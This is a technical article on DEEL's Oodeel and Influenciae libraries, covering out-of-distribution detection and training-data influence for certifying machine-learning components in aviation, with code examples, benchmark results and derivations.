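# Oodeel and Influenciae: DEEL's libraries for out-of-distribution detection and training-data influence

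## Why DEEL built the two libraries

Oodeel and Influenciae are open-source Python libraries for examining neural networks and their training data. Oodeel takes an already-trained image classifier and scores each new image, giving higher scores to images that look less like the training data. Influenciae estimates how much each training example influenced the finished model, which helps engineers find wrong labels or explain a prediction. Both come from DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a research programme run jointly by institutes in Toulouse and Quebec. It studies machine learning for aircraft, trains, cars and other systems whose failure can kill people.

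The project took shape in September 2017, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project*. Work began in France a year later and in Quebec in May 2019. The Toulouse partners are IRT Saint Exupéry, a technological research institute with industrial and academic members, and ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, which DEEL became part of in 2019. In Quebec, the aerospace research consortium CRIAQ and Laval University's Institute Intelligence and Data (IID) lead the project, with help from IVADO, a data-science institute in Montreal (ANITI, 2022).

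IRT Saint Exupéry puts DEEL's budget at €30 million and counts 27 partners, 15 of them industrial. The first phase, from 2018 to 2023, produced more than 80 publications, eight libraries (six of them open source) and over 100 deliveries to industrial partners. A second, four-year phase began in January 2024. Public funding comes from Canada's natural sciences research council, Quebec's economy ministry and the French state, through its Programme d'Investissement d'Avenir. One Quebec grant gives CRIAQ $2.9 million over five years, according to IID's *$ 2.9 million to support the completion of an AI project*. The industrial partners include Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault, Continental and the French railway SNCF, all of which lent staff to DEEL's working group on certification.

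Paul Novello started Oodeel, and Yann Pequignot, Yannick Prudent, Corentin Friedrich and Matthieu Le Goff soon joined him, according to the library's README, the introductory page for its code on GitHub (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2023). Agustin Martin Picard first made Influenciae as a research tool, with help from David Vigouroux and Thomas Fel. Lucas Hervier then joined to turn the code into something other people could use, according to that library's README (Picard, Hervier and colleagues, 2023). The four published a paper on Influenciae in November 2023. Both libraries carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code as long as they keep the copyright notice with it.

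### The certification problem

Conventional avionics software starts from written requirements. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test the code against the requirement, so an assessor can trace the program's behaviour to specific lines of code. A neural network's behaviour can't be traced this way. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), the white paper of DEEL's certification group, describes two differences from classical software: learning algorithms are stochastic, whereas classical algorithms are essentially deterministic, and data replaces instructions in determining behaviour.

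Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector. The dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes anyone in a wheelchair. Writing "person" in the requirement fixes that, but "person" then needs a definition too. The detector receives only pixels, and no series of definitions can describe a pedestrian at that level. In practice the training images complete the specification, and for some tasks they are the only specification. Delseny and colleagues conclude that a dataset has to meet the standards engineers already apply to specifications (correctness, completeness, consistency, accuracy) and may also have to represent the real environment.

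Representativeness is hard to demonstrate. A sample represents a population when it has the population's key characteristics in similar proportions, which nobody can show without knowing how the population is distributed. Some image tasks make this easier. Mammograms, for example, all show the same part of the body under a calibrated procedure and vary mainly with factors a sampler can plan for, such as age and body size. Video of an open environment varies in ways a sampler cannot plan for, unless the designers severely restrict the system's use. The working group held that one cannot guarantee representativeness for images in advance, but can detect some failures of it by comparing new inputs with the training set. The white paper describes out-of-distribution detection as the counterpart of this difficulty, which is a direct rationale for a tool like Oodeel. Its case for something like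 Influenciae is less explicit, though it counts labelling errors among the common sources of bias in a trained model.

The group did not agree on which data must be representative. One proposal was to require this only of the test set, because that set supports the final claim about performance. The proposal remained very controversial among the members because weak training data would be discovered late and at high expense, and the process would lose one layer of checking.

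No dataset will cover every situation, so the white paper also proposes monitoring the component while it runs. Simple monitors check its inputs, outputs or internal state. If something seems wrong, the system can switch to a fallback, such as a controller that performs less well but that engineers can vouch for. A monitor might measure how far operating inputs have drifted from the training inputs, or look for patterns of neuron activity that never occurred in training. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues still classed such monitors as ongoing research and wrote that "their reliability is not guaranteed".

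### A runway detector for daylight

Engineers write down a system's operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions, such as place, weather and time of day, under which they designed it to work. The term comes from automated driving, and EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, adapted it to individual machine-learning components. Data assurance is the accompanying evidence, which must show that the training and test data are correct, complete and representative enough for the intended use.

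In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), several of them from IRT Saint Exupéry and Airbus, worked through the real case of a detector that draws a box around the runway in images from an aircraft's nose camera. Their ODD begins with a cone of permitted approaches: between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The runway must carry the standard stripes at its threshold and be fully visible, and the aircraft may be in the approach cone of only one runway.

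The last restriction limited the ODD to clear daylight, because the team drew its synthetic images from Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator as a source, which made the restriction unnecessary. An ODD for such a system may therefore reflect what data the developers could get as much as what pilots need.

If an authority approved this detector for clear daylight, an image could fall inside the ODD and still be unlike anything in training. The training images in LARD, the Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset that the team built, are all synthetic, so a photograph from a real cockpit on a sunny afternoon would satisfy the ODD but come from a source the network never learned from. Cappi and colleagues also found few images in which the runway fills much of the frame, so the dataset has little coverage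 of the last moments before touchdown, even though they lie within the cone.

An input can also be familiar to the network but outside the cone. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7,868 of LARD's 12,212 training images, about 64%, lie inside the cone. If a network were trained on the full set, views from outside the cone would be familiar to it, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise no alarm even though the aircraft was somewhere the designers never meant the system to work. Dario and colleagues removed the images outside the cone before training their own model. The new version of the dataset, *LARD 2.0* (2026), tightens the approach cone, extends the domain to airports with several runways, and labels each runway as inside the ODD or in an extended zone around it.

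An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Researchers distinguish covariate shift, where fog, lighting or a different camera changes the appearance of a familiar kind of scene, from semantic shift, where the content itself is new. Position and attitude sensors can largely determine whether an aircraft is within its operational design domain (ODD) by checking it against written limits, but only a comparison with the training data can determine whether an input is OOD.

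Dario and colleagues make a further distinction that affects Oodeel. Many so-called OOD detectors use the network's outputs or internal features, so a high score may mean that the image is unusual or that the network has made an error on an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues would call these detectors "out-of-model-scope" monitors and judge them by whether they catch the model's errors. Much of what the field, including Oodeel's developers, calls OOD detection would fall into this category.

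They also tried all three kinds of monitor on 2,212 synthetic test images, using simple methods they chose themselves rather than Oodeel. Without monitoring, the runway detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. With all three monitors in series, undetected errors fell to 10.5% of the images, but the monitors also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the detector had handled them correctly. The researchers judged that availability too low for a safety-critical system. Five years after the white paper, the caution about reliability still seems right.

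### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Europe has no binding rule yet on how an applicant can certify a neural network for an aircraft. The existing guidance, proposed rule and draft standard take a similar approach.

EASA most recently summarised its position in a paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation directors. EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely "within its declared operational domain", and for controls on how developers collect, select and label data and on the data's quality and representativeness. It suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, where the boundaries of the operational domain lie and how the operator will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The paper describes the outcomes EASA wants but does not prescribe a particular OOD detector or method for tracing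 bad labels.

It does contain one point about AI-based tools. If an approved organisation uses one and somebody fully and independently verifies its output, the tool may not need qualification, meaning a formal demonstration that it can be trusted. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, EASA wants the tool qualified in proportion to the risk.

EASA's concept papers contain the detailed guidance. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist humans or cooperate with them. The proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to advanced automation, where a human may not be present at all, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). EASA is also drafting rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing detailed specifications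 for trustworthy AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to add this generic framework to the rules for each branch of aviation, but EASA's September paper lists only the first notice.

The industry standard is late. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing it jointly as ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told a meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration that they aimed to publish in June 2026. By late October 2026, the page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still showed a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a companion document on use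 cases due in mid-2027.

Cappi and colleagues outline what the final version is likely to require, based on the draft as it stood in 2024. Developers would describe the ODD of the machine-learning component as a set of parameters, each with a range and, where applicable, a distribution. They would trace the ODD to the datasets and back, to ensure that every part of the domain has data and that all the data corresponds to some part of the domain. They would also plan for outliers, edge cases and novelties. A dataset would count as representative if it covered the full range of every parameter and matched the distribution specified for it.

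That definition avoids the white paper's impasse by replacing the unknown real-world distribution with one that engineers have written down. This makes the check feasible, but it doesn't cover properties that nobody thought to make a parameter. A comparison with the training data itself could still be useful for those. Under the draft as it stood in 2024, developers should demonstrate the quality of all the datasets or, for less critical applications, at least of the test set, which was a compromise on the question that had divided DEEL's working group.

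### Stated aims and inferred ones

Novello wrote *Oodeel* to streamline DEEL's research on OOD detection and to encourage the programme's industrial partners to adopt the methods. *Influenciae* is meant for finding problematic training samples, explaining predictions and validating the quality of datasets and of the models trained on them. Neither README claims that the library meets a standard or that its output would satisfy an authority.

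It is still fair to infer that DEEL hoped the tools would contribute to certification. Both READMEs point readers to the white paper. Picard and Vigouroux, who co-wrote Influenciae, belonged to the DEEL core team, which is thanked in the white paper for its part in the discussions. Vigouroux later co-authored the runway study. For a March 2024 webinar on Oodeel, ANITI stressed safety-critical applications and models that may already be in production. Whether an assessor could accept the tools' output as evidence depends partly on how well they perform.

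### How to read a detection score

Two metrics are common in tests of OOD detectors, and Oodeel can compute both. OOD is the positive class for both here, so a detection means flagging an unfamiliar input and a false positive means flagging an ordinary one.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it involves no threshold, but it doesn't closely reflect operational use, where someone has to choose the score at which to reject an image.

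FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, so lower is better. Suppose the OOD set is 1,000 foggy images and the ID set is 1,000 clear ones. If the threshold that flags 950 of the foggy images also flags 200 of the clear ones, FPR95 is 20%.

Some papers reverse the classes and treat ID as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the example, this is the share of foggy images accepted when 950 clear ones are accepted. The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely, and neither can be calculated from the other without the underlying scores. AUROC stays the same as long as the direction of the score is reversed too.

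Both figures are also specific to a particular pair of datasets. The introductory example in the Oodeel README pairs handwritten digits with pictures of clothing, and a detector that easily separates those two may still fail to distinguish a clear runway from a slightly hazy one.

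## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with oodeel

Oodeel's detectors are post-hoc, meaning a team can add one to a trained classifier without retraining it or changing its predictions. The library works with PyTorch and TensorFlow image classifiers, and its installer leaves the choice of framework to the user. The Oodeel page for version 0.4.0 lists regular tests with versions up to PyTorch 2.6 and TensorFlow 2.15.

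### From a trained model to a threshold

Every detector has a `fit` method and a `score` method. `fit` takes the model and, if the detector needs them, a set of training images and the layers to use. `score` returns one number per image, along with the model's logits (its output for each class before conversion to probabilities) and any labels. A higher number always means a less familiar image, because Oodeel reverses the sign of scores that originally measured confidence.

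A complete run with DKNN, a nearest-neighbour detector, looks like this:

```python
import numpy as np
from oodeel.methods import DKNN
from oodeel.eval.metrics import bench_metrics

detector = DKNN()
detector.fit(model, fit_dataset=train_ds, feature_layers_id=[-2])

id_scores, _ = detector.score(id_test_ds)
ood_scores, _ = detector.score(ood_test_ds)
print(bench_metrics((id_scores, ood_scores),
                    metrics=["auroc", "fpr95tpr"]))

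calibration_scores, _ = detector.score(calibration_ds)
threshold = np.quantile(calibration_scores, 0.95)
new_scores, _ = detector.score(new_ds)
flagged = new_scores > threshold
```

Each dataset here is a PyTorch DataLoader or a TensorFlow Dataset, with the same preprocessing as in training. The value −2 selects the second-to-last layer. You can also select a layer by name, which is safer than using its position.

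Oodeel has no built-in threshold, so the user has to write the last four lines. DEEL's code reference, *OOD methods*, describes a direct call to a detector as returning zeros and ones, but the code returns the scores. The usual way to choose a threshold is to use a calibration set of ID images kept out of training. With 1,000 of them, a threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores flags about 50, and it should flag about 5% of later images from the same distribution. Training images are a poor substitute because the network has already fitted them, so they tend to score as unusually familiar, which would put the threshold too low. A calibration set fixes only the rate of false alarms, so the team also needs some unfamiliar images to measure how many the detector catches.

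*Presentation of OODEEL* (Novello, 2024) described two common ways to get ID and OOD test data. A dataset-wise test treats one dataset as ID and a different one as OOD, such as handwritten digits and photographs. A class-wise test splits a single dataset, so that the digits 0 to 4 are ID and 5 to 9 are OOD. Class-wise tests are usually harder because the images share a source and a style. They also require a model trained without the OOD classes. Oodeel's `split_by_class` function divides the data but does not retrain the model, so if the model was trained on all ten digits, the images labeled OOD will come from classes it was trained on. The library includes basic functions for training a model on only the ID classes.

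Anyone following older tutorials should expect some errors. The code on DEEL's documentation home page still loads data with the `OODDataset` class, but the examples for version 0.4.0 use `load_data_handler` instead.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

Oodeel lists 15 methods, of which 12 are detectors and three are modifications that work with some of the others. The simplest detectors use only the logits. If $l_c$ is the logit for class $c$, then maximum softmax probability (MSP), maximum logit score (MLS) and Energy are:

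$$s_{\text{MSP}} = -\max_c \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}} \qquad s_{\text{MLS}} = -\max_c l_c \qquad s_{\text{Energy}} = -\log \sum_c e^{l_c}$$

The fraction in MSP is the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. In the code, MSP is the MLS detector with its output activation set to softmax. None of the three needs training images.

They can disagree about the same image. Take a classifier with three classes and three inputs, with the values shown before the sign change, so that higher means more familiar:

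| Input | Logits | MSP | MLS | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 1, 0) | 0.999 | 8 | 8.00 |
| B | (3, 2.5, 2) | 0.506 | 3 | 3.68 |
| C | (10, 9.5, 0) | 0.62 | 10 | 10.47 |

All three scores rank B as the least familiar input. C looks doubtful by MSP but is the most familiar of the three by MLS and Energy. MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, and C has a close runner-up. MLS uses only the largest logit, so the runner-up doesn't affect it. The logits alone aren't enough to tell whether C belongs to a known class. MSP could wrongly flag C if it is an ordinary photograph of a dog that could belong to either of two known breeds, while MLS is likely to miss C if it is a new kind of animal with features of both.

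Entropy and GEN (generalised entropy) also use the softmax probabilities, but they use more than just the largest one. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. GEN adds up $p^{0.1}(1-p)^{0.1}$ over the 100 largest probabilities by default, and the small exponent makes the sum sensitive to classes with very low probabilities.

ODIN changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's confidence in its current prediction, divides the new logits by a "temperature" of 1,000 and takes the largest softmax probability. The method relies on this change raising confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It takes more computation than MSP because it needs gradients for every image.

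### Scores from inside the network

A network's inner layers turn an image into a vector of activations, called features. Feature-based detectors compare a new image's features $z$ with those of the training images, usually at the second-to-last layer.

Mahalanobis computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, averaged over the classes. Its score is half the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units that allow for how much the features normally vary in each direction:

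$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = \min_c \tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{+}(z-\mu_c)$$

where $\Sigma^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance matrix. RMDS, the relative version, subtracts the corresponding distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training data, so that features unusual for every class count for less.

DKNN (deep nearest neighbours) makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It scales every feature vector to length one, stores the training vectors and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest, with $k=50$ by default:

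$$s_{\text{DKNN}} = \lVert \bar z - \bar z_{(k)} \rVert^2, \qquad \bar z = z / \lVert z \rVert$$

SHE averages the features of correctly classified training images for each class, then compares an input's features with these averages using a dot product. Gram measures how strongly the channels of a layer activate together and adds up how far these correlations fall outside their normal range for the predicted class. The original method defined that range by the minimum and maximum in the training data. DEEL uses the 1st and 99th percentiles instead, because the range between the minimum and maximum widens as the training set grows, until almost nothing falls outside it.

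VIM uses both features and outputs. It finds the directions that account for 99% of the variance in the training features, measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside them, then scales that amount and adds it to the Energy score. VIM can therefore score an image as unfamiliar even when the logits indicate a confident prediction.

The remaining methods, ReAct, ASH and SCALE, change the activations before oodeel computes an output-based score. ReAct clips unusually large activations, ASH removes most of the small ones and rescales the rest, and SCALE rescales without removing any. Users can turn on one of the three at a time as an option of MSP, MLS, Energy, Entropy, GEN or ODIN.

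It is worth checking the default settings before comparing results. Mahalanobis, RMDS and SHE perturb the input unless the user sets `eps` to zero. The documentation lists a default perturbation of 0.02 for Mahalanobis, but the code uses 0.002. For DKNN, it lists a default of one neighbour, but the code uses 50.

### Circuit boards and satellite images

Novello tested six of the detectors on discovering unknown electronic components, using a DEEL dataset of 10,000 small colour images in 27 classes. A ResNet20, a small image network, learned 20 classes of similar shape, size and colour and reached 97.8% accuracy on them. The other seven classes served as OOD. He also tested four detectors on EuroSAT, a public set of 27,000 satellite images. The network learned rural classes such as forest and river. Highways served as near-OOD (similar to the training data), and industrial and residential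 areas served as far-OOD.

| Detector | Circuit boards, AUROC | Circuit boards, FPR95 | EuroSAT near-OOD, AUROC | EuroSAT far-OOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1.0 | 0% | – | – |
| DKNN | 0.9999 | 0.08% | 0.918 | 0.926 |
| VIM | 0.992 | 4.2% | 0.795 | 0.850 |
| ODIN | 0.538 | 91.9% | – | – |
| MLS | 0.356 | 94.8% | 0.872 | 0.906 |
| Energy | 0.345 | 95.4% | 0.872 | 0.906 |

An AUROC of 0.345 is worse than chance. A random unknown component got a higher Energy score than a random known one only about a third of the time, which means the network tended to produce larger logits for components it had never seen. Reversing the sign would raise the AUROC to 0.655, but knowing to reverse it would require labelled unknowns, and the same reversal would make the working detector on EuroSAT fail.

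The slides don't give a cause. One plausible inference is that the 20 known classes resemble one another, so the network learned fine distinctions among them and gave them moderate logits. A component with a bolder shape or colour could then activate the same features more strongly and get a larger logit for some wrong class. Its features would still lie far from all the training examples, as the Mahalanobis and DKNN results suggest. Choosing similar-looking known classes may also have made the task unusually easy for these two methods, so their near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well they would do on other inspection tasks.

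The ranking changed on EuroSAT. VIM, which was excellent on circuit boards, came last, well behind MLS. DKNN was best on both OOD sets, but with its threshold set to catch 95% of the highway images, it would still wrongly flag 29.6% of the rural ones.

Another EuroSAT test measured how well VIM could identify the mistakes of a network trained on all ten classes, which had 97.6% accuracy. Novello treated correct predictions as ID and wrong ones as OOD. The AUROC was 0.893, and a threshold that flagged 5% of the correctly classified images caught 34.9% of the errors. In a batch of 10,000 images, that threshold would catch about 84 of 240 errors and raise 488 false alarms. The error rate among the accepted images would fall from 2.4% to about 1.7%. This is a modest gain for the number of images somebody would have to review, but it could be worthwhile where errors have serious consequences and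 images are quick to check.

### Combining detectors

If detectors fail on different images, combining several might work better than using any one alone. Novello, Prudent and colleagues tested this in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024). They used 28 scores from Oodeel, 12 from the individual detectors and 16 from pairing an output-based detector with ReAct, ASH or SCALE. Their ID datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-200, with larger photographs in 200 classes.

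They compared four ways to merge scores:

- Majority vote gives each detector its own threshold and flags an image if at least half of them would.
- The empirical distribution rule computes the share of calibration images whose scores are all no higher than the new image's, and flags the image if that share is large.
- The copula rule estimates the same joint distribution with a parametric formula.
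- Centre-outward quantiles extend the idea of a percentile to several dimensions, so that an image counts as extreme if its set of scores lies far out in the cloud of ID scores.

All four fit their parameters on ID data alone. Choosing which scores to combine is harder. The researchers tested all 378 pairs and used two search procedures to find larger sets without trying every one. One sampled 1,000 random sets and used a regression to find the scores that most often appeared in the best of them. The other, a beam search, repeatedly added a score to the three best sets found so far. Sets of more than four scores brought negligible improvement.

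The table gives AUROC as a percentage, as the study does. For the combinations, it shows the best of the 12 pairings of merging rule and search procedure.

| Test | Best single detector | Best combination, chosen with real OOD data | Best combination, shortlisted with proxy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 90.7 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 93.3 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.4 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
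| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 86.6 | 90.7 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.8 | 88.3 | 86.9 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 93.0 | 95.8 | 94.0 |

The 4.5-point gain on ImageNet-200 near-OOD is substantial. Scores on CIFAR-10 near-OOD hardly changed, and some combinations did slightly worse there than DKNN alone. Picking the best of 12 results after the fact also makes the combinations look a little better than they are.

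A more serious difficulty is that the search needs OOD examples. In the main experiment, these were different images from the same datasets as the final test images. For teams with no such data, Novello and colleagues proposed using other public images as proxies. But their proxy results still depend on real OOD data, because they used the proxies only to produce a shortlist of sets, then picked the best one using real OOD validation images. A team with only proxies would have to choose from the shortlist without those images.

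Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this kind of access can inflate a result. They fitted combiners on OOD images, then tested them on new images from the same OOD dataset and on a dataset not used for fitting. On CIFAR-100, a score with nothing to tune had an AUROC of 80.84. A linear combiner of 13 measurements reached 85.23 on new images from the same OOD dataset, but only 80.42 on an unseen OOD dataset. On ImageNet, the same kind of combiner kept about a third of its gain on unseen datasets. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation dataset did not inflate results on either benchmark.

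Lee and Kang cite the DEEL study but did not rerun its combinations. Those combinations are less exposed to the problem because only the choice of scores depends on OOD data, but choosing among hundreds of sets of scores still allows far more freedom than tuning one constant. The 4.5-point gain is therefore probably larger than a team would get on a kind of unfamiliar input it had not anticipated.

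### Choosing a detector

No single detector in the combination study was best on every benchmark. Energy with SCALE was the best single detector on ImageNet-200 far-OOD, at 93.0, but fell to 47.6 on CIFAR-10 far-OOD. Mahalanobis was perfect on circuit boards but scored only 64.0 on ImageNet-200 near-OOD. Gram was the best single detector for far-OOD on both CIFAR datasets but among the worst for near-OOD on CIFAR-100.

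Work from 2026 mostly strengthens that conclusion. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on the same data with different recipes. No detector was best in every case. Average detection performance improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard model, then declined slightly as newer recipes raised accuracy further. Detectors that rely on outputs or on particular activation patterns declined most, while those based on the geometry or statistics of the features were more stable. A team that retrains its classifier for higher accuracy may therefore need a different detector.

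The closest public parallel to the circuit-board test is a set of 3.1 million images from a prototype industrial sorting machine. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 22 post-hoc detectors on four food-sorting tasks built from these images and concluded that robust detection remains unsolved, even for objects very unlike the training data. Their result is a good reason not to expect DEEL's near-perfect scores on another production line.

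Results from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation images, give some support for trying feature-based detectors early. A detector from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network, and methods that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group. Even so, no detector achieved an FPR95 below 64.4%. Oodeel includes two detectors from the family, Mahalanobis and RMDS, but not Mahalanobis++, a 2025 variant that first scales the features to unit length.

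*SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) found the same reversal as on DEEL's circuit boards with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. In detecting unfamiliar types of tissue in microscope images, MSP had an AUROC of 29.9 and Energy 43.6, against 79.6 for Mahalanobis. Energy had scored above 98 on ordinary photographs. Wisell and Sekeh measured each detector's AUROC on a small labelled sample from the new domain and gave zero weight to any detector that scored 50 or below. With only 50 labelled images, this excluded four reversed detectors. Their full system also used language-model agents to choose which detectors to run, but random selection with the same weights did equally well.

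DEEL has published oodeel-benchmark, a tool for comparing chosen detectors across combinations of datasets, models, layers and settings. It saves the AUROC and the share of OOD images caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its README doesn't include a table of results or a recommended method.

The evidence suggests that the team should run a short trial on its own model rather than choose a detector from a published ranking. DKNN, Mahalanobis or RMDS, VIM, and either MLS or Energy are a sensible first set because they use different information and need little tuning. The OOD images should resemble what could plausibly go wrong in service, such as fog, a replacement camera or a component from a new supplier, and the team should hold at least one of these sources out of the selection entirely. It should drop any detector that scores near or below 0.5 on a plausible source, however well it does elsewhere.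 If two detectors then perform about equally, the one that needs less computation is the better choice. A combination is worth its extra data and complexity only if the gain persists on the held-out source.

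## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data with Influenciae

Influenciae is more directly relevant to data assurance than Oodeel because it examines the training set, whereas Oodeel only compares new inputs with it. Influenciae estimates how a model would change if an example were deleted from the training set and the model retrained. Measuring this directly for each of 50,000 images would take 50,000 extra training runs, so Influenciae makes its estimates from a model the team has already trained.

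### Deriving the influence function

Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ over $n$ examples. Suppose one example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

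The next step, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set it out, is to expand both terms to first order around the old minimum, where $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. Dropping the products of small quantities leaves

$$H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

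Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The example's gradient gives the direction in which it pushes the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement, which is larger where the loss is flat. The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss at a test point:

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

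A positive value means that giving $z$ more weight would raise the test loss, so $z$ harms that prediction, while a negative value means $z$ helps it. Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so it would change the test loss by an estimated $-I/n$.

A small example is a model that consists of a single number $\theta$, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-x)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1.

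| Value | Gradient at 4 | Estimated mean without it | Actual mean without it | Size of self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.75 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.33 | 1 |
| 10 | −6 | 2.5 | 2 | 36 |

Self-influence is an example's estimated influence on its own loss, and here its size is the squared gradient. The value 10 has by far the largest self-influence, but its score would be the same whether it was a typing error or a correct but rare measurement.

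Each estimated change is three quarters of the true one, because the formula uses the curvature of all four examples, including the one removed. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects this by dividing the estimate by $1-h$, where the leverage $h$ is the removed example's share of the curvature. Here $h$ is 1/4, so the estimated change of −1.5 becomes −2, the true change.

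The step from parameters to loss can also fail. For a test value of 3, the loss is 0.5 when the mean is 4. The formula estimates that removing 10 would lower the loss by 1.5, to an impossible −1. The loss actually stays at 0.5, because the mean moves from 4 to 2, and both are one unit from 3. The errors are unusually large here because one example is a quarter of the data, but the formula is reliable only for small changes.

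### Running an analysis

Few libraries offered influence-based explanations when Picard, Hervier and colleagues (2023), in *Influenciæ*, presented theirs. It requires TensorFlow, and its influence methods accept models for any task and any type of data, though its display functions handle only images. The following code, adapted from the *Influenciae* README, covers the three main uses:

```python
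from deel.influenciae.utils import ORDER
from deel.influenciae.influence import FirstOrderInfluenceCalculator
from deel.influenciae.common import ExactIHVP, InfluenceModel

influence_model = InfluenceModel(model, start_layer=target_layer,
                                 loss_function=loss_function)
ihvp = ExactIHVP(influence_model, train_dataset)
calculator = FirstOrderInfluenceCalculator(
    influence_model, train_dataset, ihvp)

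# Find training examples with high self-influence
suspects = calculator.compute_top_k_from_training_dataset(
    train_dataset, 200, ORDER.DESCENDING)

# Explain particular predictions
explanations = calculator.top_k(
    samples_to_explain, train_dataset, 10, ORDER.DESCENDING)

# Estimate the influence of groups
group_values = calculator.estimate_influence_values_group(
    groups_train, groups_to_explain)
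```

`InfluenceModel` wraps the trained network and sets the layer at which the calculation starts. The loss function must return one value per example instead of a batch average, and the datasets must be batched and include labels. `ExactIHVP` calculates the full inverse Hessian, and the user can substitute an approximate method if the matrix is too large.

To look for bad labels, a user can rank the training set by self-influence and have someone who knows the subject review the top-ranked examples. How many they review depends mainly on how much time they have. The library has no rule for deciding that a label is wrong.

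Both the most helpful and the most harmful training examples help explain a prediction. Zhu and Cangelosi examined both for a photograph of a samosa. The most helpful examples were other samosas with a similar triangular shape and golden-brown colour, and the harmful ones included gyoza and apple pie. If the model had called the samosa a gyoza, such a list could help a user judge whether the cause was a wrong label or a real resemblance between the dishes.

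Group influence estimates how the model would differ without a set of training examples, such as all the images from one camera. Researchers use different sign conventions for influence, so it is worth mislabelling a few examples on purpose, retraining and checking which end of the ranking they appear at.

### Why the last layer is a common choice

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. ResNet18, a common image network, has about 11 million parameters, and its full Hessian would take nearly 500 terabytes at four bytes per entry. A last layer that turns 512 features into 10 class scores has only 5,130 parameters, and its Hessian takes about 105 megabytes. The time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

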